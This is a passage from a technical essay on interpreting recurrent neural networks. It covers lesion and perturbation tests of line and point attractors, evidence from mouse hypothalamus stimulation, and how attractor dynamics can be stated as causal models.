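This experiment comes closest of these to testing whether the network needs a line attractor, because the self-connection helps carry a mode's activity from one step to the next. However, the reward also fell to zero when Hawes and Nolan removed the inputs that either of the first two modes receives from later modes. Those inputs correct errors in the estimated position, so zero reward could mean either that the memory was lost or that its errors went uncorrected. Searching for fixed points in each lesioned network might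 show whether the line had disappeared or the network was merely moving along it inaccurately.

The number of modes the network needs also depends on the test conditions. At the speeds used in training, it earned over 75 percent of the reward with only the first five modes, but it needed at least 224 to exceed 99 percent. At half speed, it earned nothing on uncued trials even with 128 modes. A researcher who tested only the training speeds could easily have dismissed the later modes as unimportant.

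### Controls that make a lesion informative

A lesion should do more harm than removing a similar amount of unrelated activity. Random directions are a poor control if they contain hardly any activity, which was a weakness of the modifier-subspace experiment. One can instead choose random directions among those the network uses and match the variance removed. The track-running network provides a rough comparison of this kind. Its third component accounts for at least as much variance as its sixth, yet clamping the third had little effect at the usual speeds. The amount of activity removed therefore can't explain the damage from clamping the sixth.

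Another control is to test a function that the lesion should spare. The two functions need to be similarly difficult, since mild general damage could ruin a hard task and leave an easy one intact. Two tasks studied by Driscoll and colleagues are a good example, since both require the same comparison of stimulus strengths but use different input channels. One lesion impaired the task for the first channel and spared the other, and a second lesion did the reverse, which general damage can't easily explain.

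Applying the lesion at several strengths also helps. In the tanh unit, the two memories merge and disappear when the self-connection falls from 2 to 1. If a task depends on those memories, performance after a long delay should collapse at about the same strength. Torre and colleagues counted critical eigenvalue pairs at μ = 0, μ = 2 and intermediate values. Plotting the switching rate against these values would show whether behaviour and stability change together.

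Even with these controls, a search for fixed points is still needed after the lesion. If the behaviour fails but the attractor remains, the lesion has broken something else. If the attractor disappears but the behaviour continues, the network didn't need that attractor on those trials. If both disappear, the evidence that the network needs the attractor is much stronger, provided the other fixed points and the network's response to input have changed little.

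### General damage and redundancy

Hawes and Nolan also showed that general damage can look like a specific deficit. When they increased every recurrent weight by 10 percent, the agent earned only 12.8 percent of the reward. Clamping the sixth component had a similar effect, but the clamp kept the activity within its usual range, while the larger weights drove it far outside.

Damage can also be indirect. Suppose the tanh unit has a constant bias of +0.6, and a second unit, always at 1, cancels it through a connection of −0.6. Silencing the second unit leaves the first with a constant input of 0.6. This is above 0.53, the value at which the negative memory disappears, so the network can no longer store a bit. The experiment shows that the network needs both attractors, but not that the silenced unit stored anything.

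Redundancy creates the opposite problem. If two tanh units store the same bit and the readout adds their activity, silencing either one leaves the readout's sign correct. From either lesion alone, one might conclude that the network doesn't need the attractors in that unit, but silencing both units destroys the memory. The number of pairs to test grows quickly with network size, reaching 130,816 for 512 units, and the redundancy may involve larger groups.

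Gated networks may be especially prone to this problem. In their study of universality, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained networks to add up an input, then removed modes one at a time from linear approximations of those networks. Plain networks integrated the input with a single mode, while gated networks used several. The modes were removed only from the approximations, not from the networks themselves, but the results suggest that removing one slow direction from a GRU could leave much of the total intact, even if the network depends on the slow directions as a group.

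### Lesions and resampling

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests whether the activity that an explanation calls important is sufficient for the behaviour, by resampling the rest from other inputs. To test necessity, one would resample the activity that the explanation calls essential and check whether the behaviour fails.

Resampling avoids some of the damage that silencing causes. The unit that cancels the bias has the value 1 on every input, so replacing its activity with its activity on another input changes nothing. Resampling correctly shows that the unit carries no information about the input, even though the network can't work without it. The choice of replacement therefore affects how important a component appears. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose another way to disable components and report that it measures their importance better than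 existing methods.

But resampling the tanh unit's state leaves both attractors in place, because it doesn't change the weights. If we replace the state once with the state from a randomly chosen trial, the output will be wrong about half the time. This shows that the network needs the information in the unit at that moment, but not that an attractor preserved it. The same test would disrupt a slowly fading memory or a signal travelling along a feedforward chain. Resampling at every step doesn't help, since the unit then never has to preserve anything. To find out what maintains the memory, one has to alter the dynamics, for example by cutting the recurrent connections.

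### This network or any network

A perfect lesion would still establish necessity only for the network under study. In the universality study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined how common particular fixed-point structures are. For each of three tasks, they trained 2880 networks, using 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and regularization with 30 random seeds each. For the 3-bit flip-flop, they represented each network's fixed points as a graph. To estimate the probabilities of moving from one fixed point to another, they started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it went. The graphs were very similar across architectures, even where the geometry of the activity differed.

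The similarity suggests that training usually produces this solution, but the flip-flop task doesn't necessarily require it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded from the comparison the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10 percent of the population. Those networks also achieved low error, so unless the search missed some fixed points or returned false ones, they solved the task with a different structure. The GRU that Smith and colleagues trained together with its reduced model is another exception, because it stored the eight memories in marginally stable points.

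Small changes to a task can also alter which attractors a network develops. Hawes and Nolan trained one network on a version of the track task in which the speed was never zero. When they set the speed to zero, the state drifted away from its usual path and the network no longer tracked position correctly. Apparently, a network can track position without a line attractor if the speed is never zero.

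For some idealised tasks, one can prove that every solution needs attractors. A network that has to report one of two values forever, without further input and despite small disturbances, needs at least two separate attractors, because runs that settle to the same attractor can't keep giving different outputs. These attractors could be cycles instead of fixed points. Real trials also end, which weakens the requirement further. The flip-flop trials in the universality study lasted 100 steps, and a memory that fades with a time constant of 100 steps would retain 37 percent of its initial value at the end.

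## What should happen when the network's state is pushed?

A state perturbation, or push, displaces the hidden state once without changing the weights, whereas a lesion changes the network's dynamics, often along with much that is unrelated to the attractor. After the push, the experimenter lets the network run and records where the state goes. Each kind of fixed point implies a different result, so pushes can test whether a claimed attractor attracts nearby states.

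### Predictions for each structure

A point attractor cancels any push that leaves the state inside its basin. A push past the basin's border sends the state to a different attractor. A line attractor cancels the part of a push that points across the line but keeps the part along it, so the state returns to the line at a new position. An unstable fixed point amplifies even a tiny push, and a saddle amplifies pushes in some directions and cancels them in others.

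For small pushes, the linearization gives numbers. Suppose the network is at a fixed point h* under constant input and the experimenter adds a displacement δ. After t steps, the remaining displacement is approximately

h(t) − h* ≈ Σᵢ λᵢᵗ (ℓᵢ · δ) rᵢ

The sum runs over the modes of the recurrent Jacobian at h*, with left eigenvectors ℓᵢ and right eigenvectors rᵢ scaled so that ℓᵢ · rᵢ = 1. The amount of the push δ that enters mode i is ℓᵢ · δ, as with the words in the sentiment networks.

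The formula ignores higher-order terms, so it fails for large pushes. At the tanh unit's upper fixed point, one step turns δ into about 0.17δ − 0.32δ², and the formula keeps only the first term. For a downward push of 0.1, the second term is about a fifth of the first, and for a push of 0.5 the two are about equal. For a push that crosses the basin border, the formula wrongly predicts a return to +0.96. In a larger network, a researcher can test the formula's range by doubling the push and checking whether the response doubles.

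Near an unstable point, the formula soon becomes inaccurate even for a small push. If we move the tanh unit from 0 to 0.01, the formula predicts a displacement of about 10 after ten steps, but by then the unit has levelled off at 0.96.

A push at right angles to a line attractor can still change the position stored along it. Suppose a network has two units, a and b, and each step adds b to a and then halves b. Every state with b = 0 is a fixed point, so the line runs along a. If we raise b by 1, b decays to zero, but a gains 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the state returns to the line two units from where it started. A push δ leaves the stored position unchanged only if ℓ · δ = 0, where ℓ is the slow mode's left eigenvector. In this network, lowering a by 2 while raising b by 1 meets that condition.

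A pushed state need not start returning to the attractor immediately, either. In their review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) note that in some networks dominated by inhibition, the state moves further away before it comes back.

### Why exact line attractors are fragile

A line attractor keeps a push along the line only if the eigenvalue in that direction has exactly the right value, which training will almost never produce. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, analysed what happens when the value is slightly off. Their first example has two units that inhibit each other in continuous time:

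dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets replace negative values with zero. While both units are below 1, their difference stays constant and their sum relaxes to 1. In continuous time, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes by a factor of e^(λt), so the persistent direction has an eigenvalue of 0 rather than the 1 it would have in discrete time. Here the difference has eigenvalue 0 and the sum has eigenvalue −2. The fixed points form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

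If we push the state from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5), the difference of 0.4 persists while the sum falls back to 1, so the state settles at (0.7, 0.3). The linear formula is exact here until a unit exceeds 1. For a push to (3, 0.5), the formula gives (1.75, −0.75), which lies beyond the end of the line, but the network settles very close to (1, 0).

If the strength of the mutual inhibition changes from 1 to 0.99, the eigenvalue for the difference becomes −0.01, and the line of fixed points collapses to a single stable point in the middle. At 1.01, the eigenvalue is +0.01, the middle becomes unstable, and the only stable points are at the two ends. A change of one part in a billion would have the same qualitative effect. Other continuous attractors are just as fragile. When Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, its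 ring of fixed points broke up into between 2 and 12 separate fixed points.

In all these cases, a slow version of the original structure survives. With an inhibition strength of 0.99, the sum still relaxes with a time constant of about 0.5, while the difference decays with a time constant of 100. The state therefore moves quickly to a line and then slowly along it.

A theorem by Fenichel guarantees this for small changes to a smooth system, provided the original set of fixed points is connected and bounded and attracts nearby states at a rate that never falls below some positive minimum. The changed system then has a slow manifold close to the original set and with the same topology. The manifold still attracts nearby states, and states on it stay on it, except possibly at its edges. Ságodi and colleagues also proved a converse. If the greatest speed along such a slow manifold is η, a change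 to the dynamics no larger than η turns it into an exact continuous attractor, so η measures how far the network is from having one.

The greatest speed on the manifold also limits the drift. Averaged over all starting positions, the error in the stored value after time t is at most t times that speed. In the example with a strength of 0.99, the difference drifts by at most about 0.01 per time unit, or about 0.1 after 10 units. In those 10 units, a state near one end drifts by 0.095, and one near the middle hardly moves. After 1000 units the bound is 10, which is useless because the difference can only range from about −1 to 1. Over times this long, the error depends on where the remaining fixed points are.

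Ságodi and colleagues then trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs of 64 to 256 units to remember an angle or track one by adding up angular velocity. Every solution they examined had a slow manifold with the topology the task required. It was usually a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, though the number of points varied widely between networks. Over the 256 steps used in training, the memory error stayed within the predicted bound. Over unlimited time, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, so two networks that performed equally well in training could differ greatly after a long delay.

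### How approximate may a line attractor be?

If no trained network has an exact line attractor, a line-attractor explanation can only be approximately true. Ságodi and colleagues propose four conditions under which a memory is close to a continuous attractor. The network's states must correspond smoothly to the remembered values, the drift must be slow, and the memory must withstand both noise in the state and small changes to the dynamics. Signals that travel along a feedforward chain fail the first condition.

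How slow the drift must be for a line attractor to be a good description depends on the task. Take the two-unit network with an inhibition strength of 1.01, whose only stable points are at the ends of the line. Over 10 time units, a difference between the units grows by about 10 percent, so a line attractor describes the response to a push well. Over 500 time units, the same difference would grow about 150-fold if nothing stopped it. By then nearly every state has reached one of the ends, and the network stores one bit. The weights are the same in both cases, so a line-attractor explanation should include the period over which it is supposed to hold.

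The gap between time constants matters too. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode lasts about ten times as long as the next two, enough to set it apart by the end of an average review. By the end of a 20-word review, however, the slowest mode keeps 98 percent of a push and the other two still keep 82 percent, so the network effectively has three slow directions. Someone who pushes the state off the line and checks 20 words later would wrongly conclude that the line doesn't attract.

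A reasonable standard is that the effect of a push along the line should last for a whole trial, and the effect of a push across it should vanish well before the trial ends. How much loss along the line is acceptable depends on the readout. A network that has to output a total can't tolerate a uniform leak, but a network that only has to output the total's sign can, because the total keeps its sign as it shrinks unless later inputs are large enough to reverse it.

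### Pushing neurons in living brains

Neuroscientists developed these tests because they can't read a brain's equations. Khona and Fiete list five predictions of attractor models:

1. Activity stays near a set of states with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.
2. After a push, activity returns quickly to that set.
3. The set remains the same over time, across conditions, during sleep, and without input that selects particular states.
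4. In circuits that add up a signal, equal changes in the external variable correspond to equal distances along the set.
5. The wiring has a matching structure.

Khona and Fiete regard the wiring as supporting evidence only, and they warn that the first two predictions are necessary but not sufficient. Activity can return after a push because a different circuit feeds in the correct pattern. For example, a unit that only copies its input recovers from every push in one step, although it stores nothing. They therefore treat the third prediction as decisive. In an artificial network, the experimenter can test it directly by holding the input constant and checking whether the network restores several different states, since the copying unit would restore only one.

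The review describes experiments in a premotor area of the mouse brain, where activity moves towards one of two states while the animal waits to respond. After a disturbance, the activity either recovered or jumped to the other state, and when it jumped, the animal made the wrong response. The tanh unit also recovers if a push leaves it inside its basin, and moves to the other state if the push takes it across the border.

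The first experiment to test a line attractor in mammals by pushing selected neurons targeted the hypothalamus, where a group of neurons helps control aggression. In 2023, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* predicted that activity in this region would return quickly to the line after a push. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction in male mice. The experiment required holding the mice's heads still, so they could not fight and instead watched other mice fight.

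Vinograd and colleagues fitted a switching linear model to the recorded activity. The model had a slow dimension, x₁, along an approximate line attractor, and a faster dimension, x₂. After removing the fighting mice, they used light to stimulate the five reliably responding neurons that contributed most to either x₁ or x₂. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

In eight mice, stimulating the x₁ neurons moved activity along the line. After each pulse, activity fell back slowly but not to its starting level, so the effects of successive pulses added up. In seven mice, stimulating the x₂ neurons pushed activity off the line, and it then returned to near where it had been. In the most informative test, Vinograd and colleagues first moved activity along the line with x₁ stimulation and then pushed it off with x₂ stimulation. Activity returned to the new position instead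 of the original baseline, which a single point attractor can't explain. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons from outside both groups didn't move activity along either dimension.

The pulses stopped adding up after the third, which Vinograd and colleagues take as a sign that the line has a limited length. A leak alone would also produce a plateau, but probably not so soon. With the observed time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, activity loses 10 to 33 percent in 20 seconds, so after three equal pulses a leaky integrator would have reached only 26 to 70 percent of its plateau. The later pulses may also have excited the neurons less.

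Other x₁ neurons also accumulated the pulses, even after Vinograd and colleagues excluded all cells within 50 micrometres of the targets, which stray light might have reached. This suggests that the accumulation did not come only from slow processes inside the five stimulated cells. Across mice, stronger connections among the x₁ neurons went with slower decay along the line (r² = 0.87). This is good evidence that interactions between neurons help to sustain the activity. The experiment doesn't show that behaviour depends on the line, because the stimulation had no obvious effect on what the head-fixed mice did.

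A companion experiment tested prediction more strictly. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, briefly inhibited neurons in the same region in freely moving female mice. The activity left the line and returned to the nearest point on it. They had fitted their model without data from the stimulation periods or the 20 seconds after each one. The model still predicted the paths back, though this result comes from only three mice.

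Liu and colleagues also found that the line attractor disappeared on days when the females were not receptive to mating. Taken literally, this violates the requirement that the attractor stay the same across conditions. But hormones can change the properties of neurons, which is more like changing a network's weights than its input. A later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), still describes these structures as approximate line attractors.

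### Which pushes are most informative?

In an artificial network, the experimenter can set every unit, whereas Vinograd and colleagues could only stimulate a few cells and had to infer the line from a fitted model. The experimenter can therefore push the state in exactly the direction the theory requires, including one with ℓ · δ = 0. The experimenter can also run the same trial twice, with identical input and noise, and push the state in only one run, so that any difference between the runs is due to the push. This comparison works even while the network is processing a sentence or making a decision, when its state would be moving without a push. Repeated pushes can also locate a basin's border. If the state returns after one push but not after a larger one in the same direction, halving the interval between the two push sizes ten times locates a border to within a thousandth of the original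 interval.

When the equations are unknown, the choice of pushes matters more. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, studied how to recover hidden dynamics from recordings that include stimulation. Their model updates a low-dimensional state x by

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

The function g describes the circuit's own dynamics, and B determines which variables the stimulation u reaches. The mask m(t) is 0 for stimulated variables and 1 for the rest, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Stimulation therefore replaces a variable's value instead of adding to it, and for that step the value does not depend on the variable's own past.

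Without interventions, different hidden dynamics can produce identical recordings. Tolle and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, interventions remove this ambiguity, except about the order, scale and zero point of the variables. One condition is that for every pair of variables, some intervention affects one and not the other, because we couldn't distinguish two variables that stimulation always moved together.

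The method was tested on simulations of a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable points, which can all produce the same trajectories in a decision task. A linear version of the model recovered the first two but merged the two stable points into one. The nonlinear version recovered all three, so even with interventions, the model must be able to express the mechanism.

For the system with two stable points, accuracy rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600. At a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped most, and irregular timing also helped. Pulses of equal strength at regular intervals worked worst. The tanh unit suggests why varying the strength matters so much. When the unit starts at +0.96, it always returns after a downward push of 0.5, and a push of 1.5 always flips the bit. Pushes have to vary in strength to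 show both outcomes and the border between them.

The guarantees apply only to regions of state space that the network visits during the experiment. They also assume that stimulation completely overrides the variable's previous value. Real electrodes may not do this, although the method tolerated some departure from the assumption in simulations. On recordings from one epilepsy patient, the nonlinear model predicted responses to stimulation at a site that was not in its training data with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model, but the nearest training site was only 3.5 millimetres away.

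Tolle and colleagues also found that a model could reconstruct the observed activity almost perfectly even when its hidden dynamics were wrong. Free-running prediction was a much better indicator of whether the hidden dynamics were right.

### Pushes to states the network never visits

Both pushes and interchange interventions can create states that never occur in normal operation, and the network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states lie in the unit disc. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Unless the set of natural states is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, swapping coordinates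 between enough pairs of states will eventually produce a state outside it. Grant and colleagues also found that three standard methods, including distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states.

Some unnatural states are harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the right sign has no effect. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which a patch gives the expected result for the wrong reason. The network has three hidden units, and any activity in them makes it answer "A". Natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and B inputs activate none. The researcher adds the average difference between A and B states to a B state to turn the answer into A. The answer changes, as one would expect if this direction carried the class. But for one of the two B states, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which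 no natural input activates.

A patch can also have effects that the test misses. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives the expected answer A when a context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives C, even though the unpatched network never gives C for context values below 1, so an experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this effect.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural states that have the values the high-level model assigns after the swap, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training the map on the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched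 and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on.

Keeping the pushed state closer to the network's natural states reduces the risk of a misleading result but doesn't eliminate it, because even a small displacement can activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful displacements from harmless ones, and they stress that whether a displacement is harmful depends on the claim being tested.

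### When leaving the normal range is the purpose

Calling a line an attractor means that nearby states move toward it, so an experimenter who allowed only states on the line could never test the claim. Grant and colleagues' penalty would be counterproductive here, because averaging natural states with the same position on the line gives a state on or near the line, without the displacement whose decay the experimenter wants to measure.

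A push that moves the stored position should leave the network in a state like those it reaches by itself at the new position, because the test concerns the value the network normally uses. Otherwise, the output may change through a pathway that the network never uses during the task.

Even a test of attraction can mislead if it pushes the state to a value that no input could produce. If we set the tanh unit to 3, the next state is almost exactly 1, and the unit soon returns to 0.96. This return is poor evidence of attraction because tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a tanh unit with no memory would also return from 3. Setting the unit to 0.3 is more informative because ordinary pulses carry it through such values, and its return depends on the self-connection that stores the bit.

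The size of natural disturbances is therefore a useful guide to how hard to push. In the Yelp GRU, an experimenter could start with pushes about as large as the excursions that follow words such as "not", in directions the network already uses, and then increase them. If the return rate matches the eigenvalues for small pushes and changes gradually for larger ones, the linearization describes the attraction well. If the return suddenly speeds up and normally silent units become active, a different mechanism is probably producing the return.

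The state's return to the line after a push also doesn't show that the network needs the attraction for its task. If neither the inputs nor any noise ever moves the state off the line, the line could attract strongly without affecting the network's answers. Testing this would require weakening the attraction while leaving motion along the line unchanged, then measuring performance on ordinary trials.

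## Can a set of attractors be stated as a high-level causal model?

We can predict the effects of many pushes without eigenvalues. If a push leaves the tanh unit's state above 0, the unit ends up storing a positive bit, and if the push leaves it below 0, a negative one. This rule is a causal model with one variable, the bit. The model meets the causal-abstraction standard only if interventions on the network have the effects it predicts. Whether they do depends on the inputs, how long the network has to settle, and which interventions we allow.

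### A causal model without loops

The units of a recurrent network influence each other in loops, and the tanh unit even influences itself. Causal models with loops are awkward because their equations can have several solutions or none. We can avoid the loops by unrolling the network in time, which means treating the hidden state at each step as a separate variable:

h(1) = F(h(0), x(0)), h(2) = F(h(1), x(1)), h(3) = F(h(2), x(2)), …

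Every arrow now points from one step to the next, so the model is acyclic, and the mechanism F is the same at every step. A push at step 5 is a hard intervention, like overwriting a layer of a transformer, because it replaces the equation for h(5) with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Changing a weight, by contrast, alters F at every step.

A high-level model of the attractors should have the same form. It needs a variable A(t) for each step, whose value is the name of an attractor, and one rule G that applies at every step:

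A(t+1) = G(A(t), x(t))

### From states to attractors

The obvious alignment map, which we call the basin map B, sends each state to the attractor whose basin contains it. Basins change with the input, so we define them for the input the network receives between events, usually zero. For the tanh unit, B(h) is the sign of h and is undefined at h = 0, the border between the basins.

The rule G exists only if the name of the current attractor, together with the input, is enough to predict the next one. So for every allowed input x and any two states h and h′:

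if B(h) = B(h′), then B(F(h, x)) = B(F(h′, x))

In other words, for any given input, all states in the same basin must have successors in the same basin. We can then find G(a, x) by applying the input x to any state in the basin of a and checking which basin the result is in. If the network and the high-level model agree at the start, they agree after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. They also agree after a push, as long as we set A(t) to the basin of the new state.

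Total cholesterol shows what goes wrong when a condition of this kind fails. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recall that researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and that diets meant to change it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can therefore produce the same total but different outcomes, so the total alone does not determine the risk. Similarly, if two states in one basin respond differently to the same pulse, knowing which attractor the network is in is not enough to predict the pulse's effect.

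Without input, the condition always holds, because a state can't leave its basin while the input stays constant. This is true of any network with attractors, trained or untrained, so it isn't evidence for an explanation. The informative cases are the inputs that move the state between basins. The network's output must also follow from A(t), because otherwise a map that gave every state the same name would satisfy the condition without explaining anything.

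### Strong pulses and weak pulses

Suppose the tanh unit receives pulses of +3 and −3, with zero input in between. Its state always lies between −1 and 1, so 2h + 3 is always positive and 2h − 3 is always negative. The next state therefore has the sign of the pulse, whatever the previous state was. The high-level rule is that the bit takes the sign of a pulse when one arrives and otherwise stays the same. This rule is exact for every sequence of pulses and for a push to any state except 0. The same argument works for all pulses of size 2 or more.

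Pulses of +1 break the condition. From −0.4, the next state is tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, whereas from −0.9 it is tanh(−0.8), or about −0.66. Both starting states are in the negative basin, but their successors are in different basins. So whether pulses of +1 flip the bit depends on their timing. The table shows what happens to a unit that starts at rest at −0.96.

| Steps without input between pulses | State after the first, second and third pulse | When the bit flips |
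|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.72, −0.42, +0.16 | On the third pulse |
| 1 | −0.72, −0.66, −0.62 | On the 17th pulse |
| 2 | −0.72, −0.71, −0.71 | Never |

Each pulse moves the state towards the border, and the state needs time to fall back. It recovers almost completely with two steps between pulses, but with only one step it recovers slightly too little each time, and the shortfalls add up.

A pulse strong enough to flip a resting unit can also fail if it comes right after an opposite pulse. A pulse of +1.95 flips a unit resting at −0.96. Immediately after a pulse of −1.95, however, the unit's state is −0.999. A pulse of +1.95 then raises it only to −0.05, and it returns to −0.96. A two-state model based on well-spaced pulses would wrongly predict a flip.

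The two-state model therefore needs an assumption about settling time. If at least two steps without input follow every pulse of +1 or −1, a unit that starts at rest is always above 0.94 or below −0.94 when the next pulse arrives. The rule that such pulses leave the bit unchanged then holds exactly. Pushes can require a longer wait. After a push to −0.01, the unit takes six steps to get below −0.5, where a pulse of +1 can no longer flip it. Each halving of the distance to 0 adds about one step, so no fixed settling time is long enough for every state in the basin.

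Giving the high-level variable more values doesn't solve this problem. For every number n, there is a negative state from which a pulse of +1 flips the bit if it arrives after n steps without input, but not if it arrives after n + 1. These states respond differently to the same inputs, so each needs its own high-level value. No finite model is exact if the experimenter may push the unit to any state and send pulses at any time.

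### Which interventions the model covers

Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation between two causal models using one map between their states and another between their allowed interventions. For every allowed intervention on the detailed model, translating the resulting distribution of outcomes must give the distribution that the simpler model predicts under the corresponding intervention. Every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model. The intervention map must also preserve which interventions include others. For example, if we push the network at steps 3 and 8, the translation of the two pushes together must include the translation of the push at step 3 alone.

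The definition compares distributions, so whether a model is exact depends on how often each input occurs. If pulses of +1 always come at least three steps apart, a model that ignores them can be exact. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that a convenient choice of distribution can hide real differences between two models, and they require agreement for every distribution. The model that ignores pulses of +1 fails this stricter test if three such pulses can occur in a row. The rule for pulses of +3 and −3 passes it and also meets the strictest definition in their paper, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. Here each group is one unit at one step.

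With more units, we have to be careful about which of them we set. Consider two units, p and q, that excite each other:

p(t+1) = ½p(t) + ½ tanh(2q(t))

q(t+1) = ½q(t) + ½ tanh(2p(t))

This network also stores one bit. If p + q is positive, it stays positive and the state settles at about (0.96, 0.96). If p + q is negative, the state settles at about (−0.96, −0.96). The basin map is therefore the sign of p + q.

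Now suppose we set p to 0.5 and leave q alone. Beckers and Halpern derive the matching high-level intervention from the map. They take all the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention, map them to high-level states, and look for a high-level intervention that allows exactly those states. With p at 0.5, the sum can still have either sign, so the rule equates this intervention with doing nothing. That is wrong for some starting states, such as (−0.3, −0.2) in the negative basin, where setting p to 0.5 makes the sum positive and flips the bit.

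Beckers and Halpern illustrate the same problem with a falling object. The detailed model has the object's velocity, height and mass, and the simpler one has only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone is compatible with every combination of energies, so it counts as no intervention in the simpler model, although it changes both energies. They forbid it and allow only interventions that set all three quantities together. In the two-unit network, a test of the stored bit therefore has to set p and q together.

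A model with several bits raises a related difficulty. In the 3-bit flip-flop, setting the whole hidden state sets all three bits, so no single setting means "set the first bit and leave the others as they are". On any particular run, we can still choose a state that sets the first bit and keeps the other two. Beckers and Halpern accept models whose variables can only be set jointly, but they call an abstraction strong only if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

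The basin map isn't linear in general, but the dynamics fix it in advance. A researcher therefore can't keep adjusting it to make the swaps succeed, as they could with the non-linear maps that match any network to any algorithm. The basin map can still compute something the network hasn't yet computed, as the rotation did for the adder, because finding a state's basin normally means running the network until it settles. If a decision network holds the raw evidence for a while and then drifts to one of two attractors, the decision can be read from the basin map from the start.

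### Leaving time out

The basin model has a variable for every time step. Causality researchers have also built models without time, which describe only the state a system settles into. Interventions in these equilibrium models are clamps, which hold a variable constant for the whole run.

In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) start with differential equations and set every rate of change to zero. Each resulting equation belongs to one variable. To predict the effect of clamping a variable, they replace its equation with the clamped value and solve the equations again. When each equation gives its variable as a function of the others, the equations form a structural causal model.

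One of their examples is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction, between two walls. If the springs are all equal, each mass comes to rest halfway between its neighbours. With walls at 0 and 4, three masses rest at 1, 2 and 3. If we clamp the middle mass at 3, the equations for the outer two still hold, so they come to rest at 1.5 and 3.5.

Mooij and colleagues prove that clamping the system and then deriving its equilibrium model gives the same result as deriving the model and then clamping it. The proof assumes that the system has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting state, with and without the relevant clamps. They note that the assumption can be weakened to cover only a subset of starting states. For a network with several attractors, we could then build a separate model for each basin, but none could describe a switch between basins.

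For discrete time, Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for the linear system

h(t+1) = A h(t) + e

where the disturbance e varies between runs but stays constant within each run. The matrix A must be a contraction, which means that every step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. The equilibrium model then has one equation for each unit:

hᵢ = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ hⱼ + eᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

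The theorem shows that this model is an exact transformation of the unrolled system. It also shows how a causal model with loops can arise from one without them, because the equilibrium equations can refer to each other in a circle.

The restriction to linear systems rules out separate attractors. If a linear system leaves two states unchanged under the same input, it also leaves every state on the line through them unchanged. Rubenstein and colleagues remark that one can relax linearity if one accepts equations without an explicit solution. The contraction assumption is the more serious obstacle, because a contraction moves any two states closer together, while two fixed points stay the same distance apart. Near 0, the tanh unit doubles the distance between states, so it isn't a contraction. Cutting its self-connection from 2 to 0.5 makes it one, but leaves it with a single fixed point,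 so it can no longer store a bit.

More recent theory makes the same assumption. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, prove that a causal model with loops has exactly one solution for every subset of its variables if its equations form a contraction. This remains true if an intervention shifts the output of a variable's equation or multiplies it by a factor between −1 and 1. Counterfactuals under these interventions are therefore well defined, but the theory can't cover a network that stores items in separate attractors.

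### When the starting state matters

Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, dropped the assumption of a single equilibrium and proved that every equilibrium the system reaches is a solution of the matching structural causal model. That model can have several solutions, and it doesn't specify which one a given run will reach. For the tanh unit without input, the solutions are the two memories and the unstable point at 0.

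A network with memory is useful because its behavior depends on its starting state. At the beginning of a delay, that state is whatever the last pulse left behind, including the stored item. An equilibrium model without the starting state lists the possible memories but can't predict which one the network will hold.

We could add the starting state to the model as an outside influence. This works for the tanh unit, whose resting state without input is 0.96 times the sign of h(0). *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) proves that it doesn't always work. The paper's example is a chemical reaction in which an enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C, which then releases a product P and the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out.

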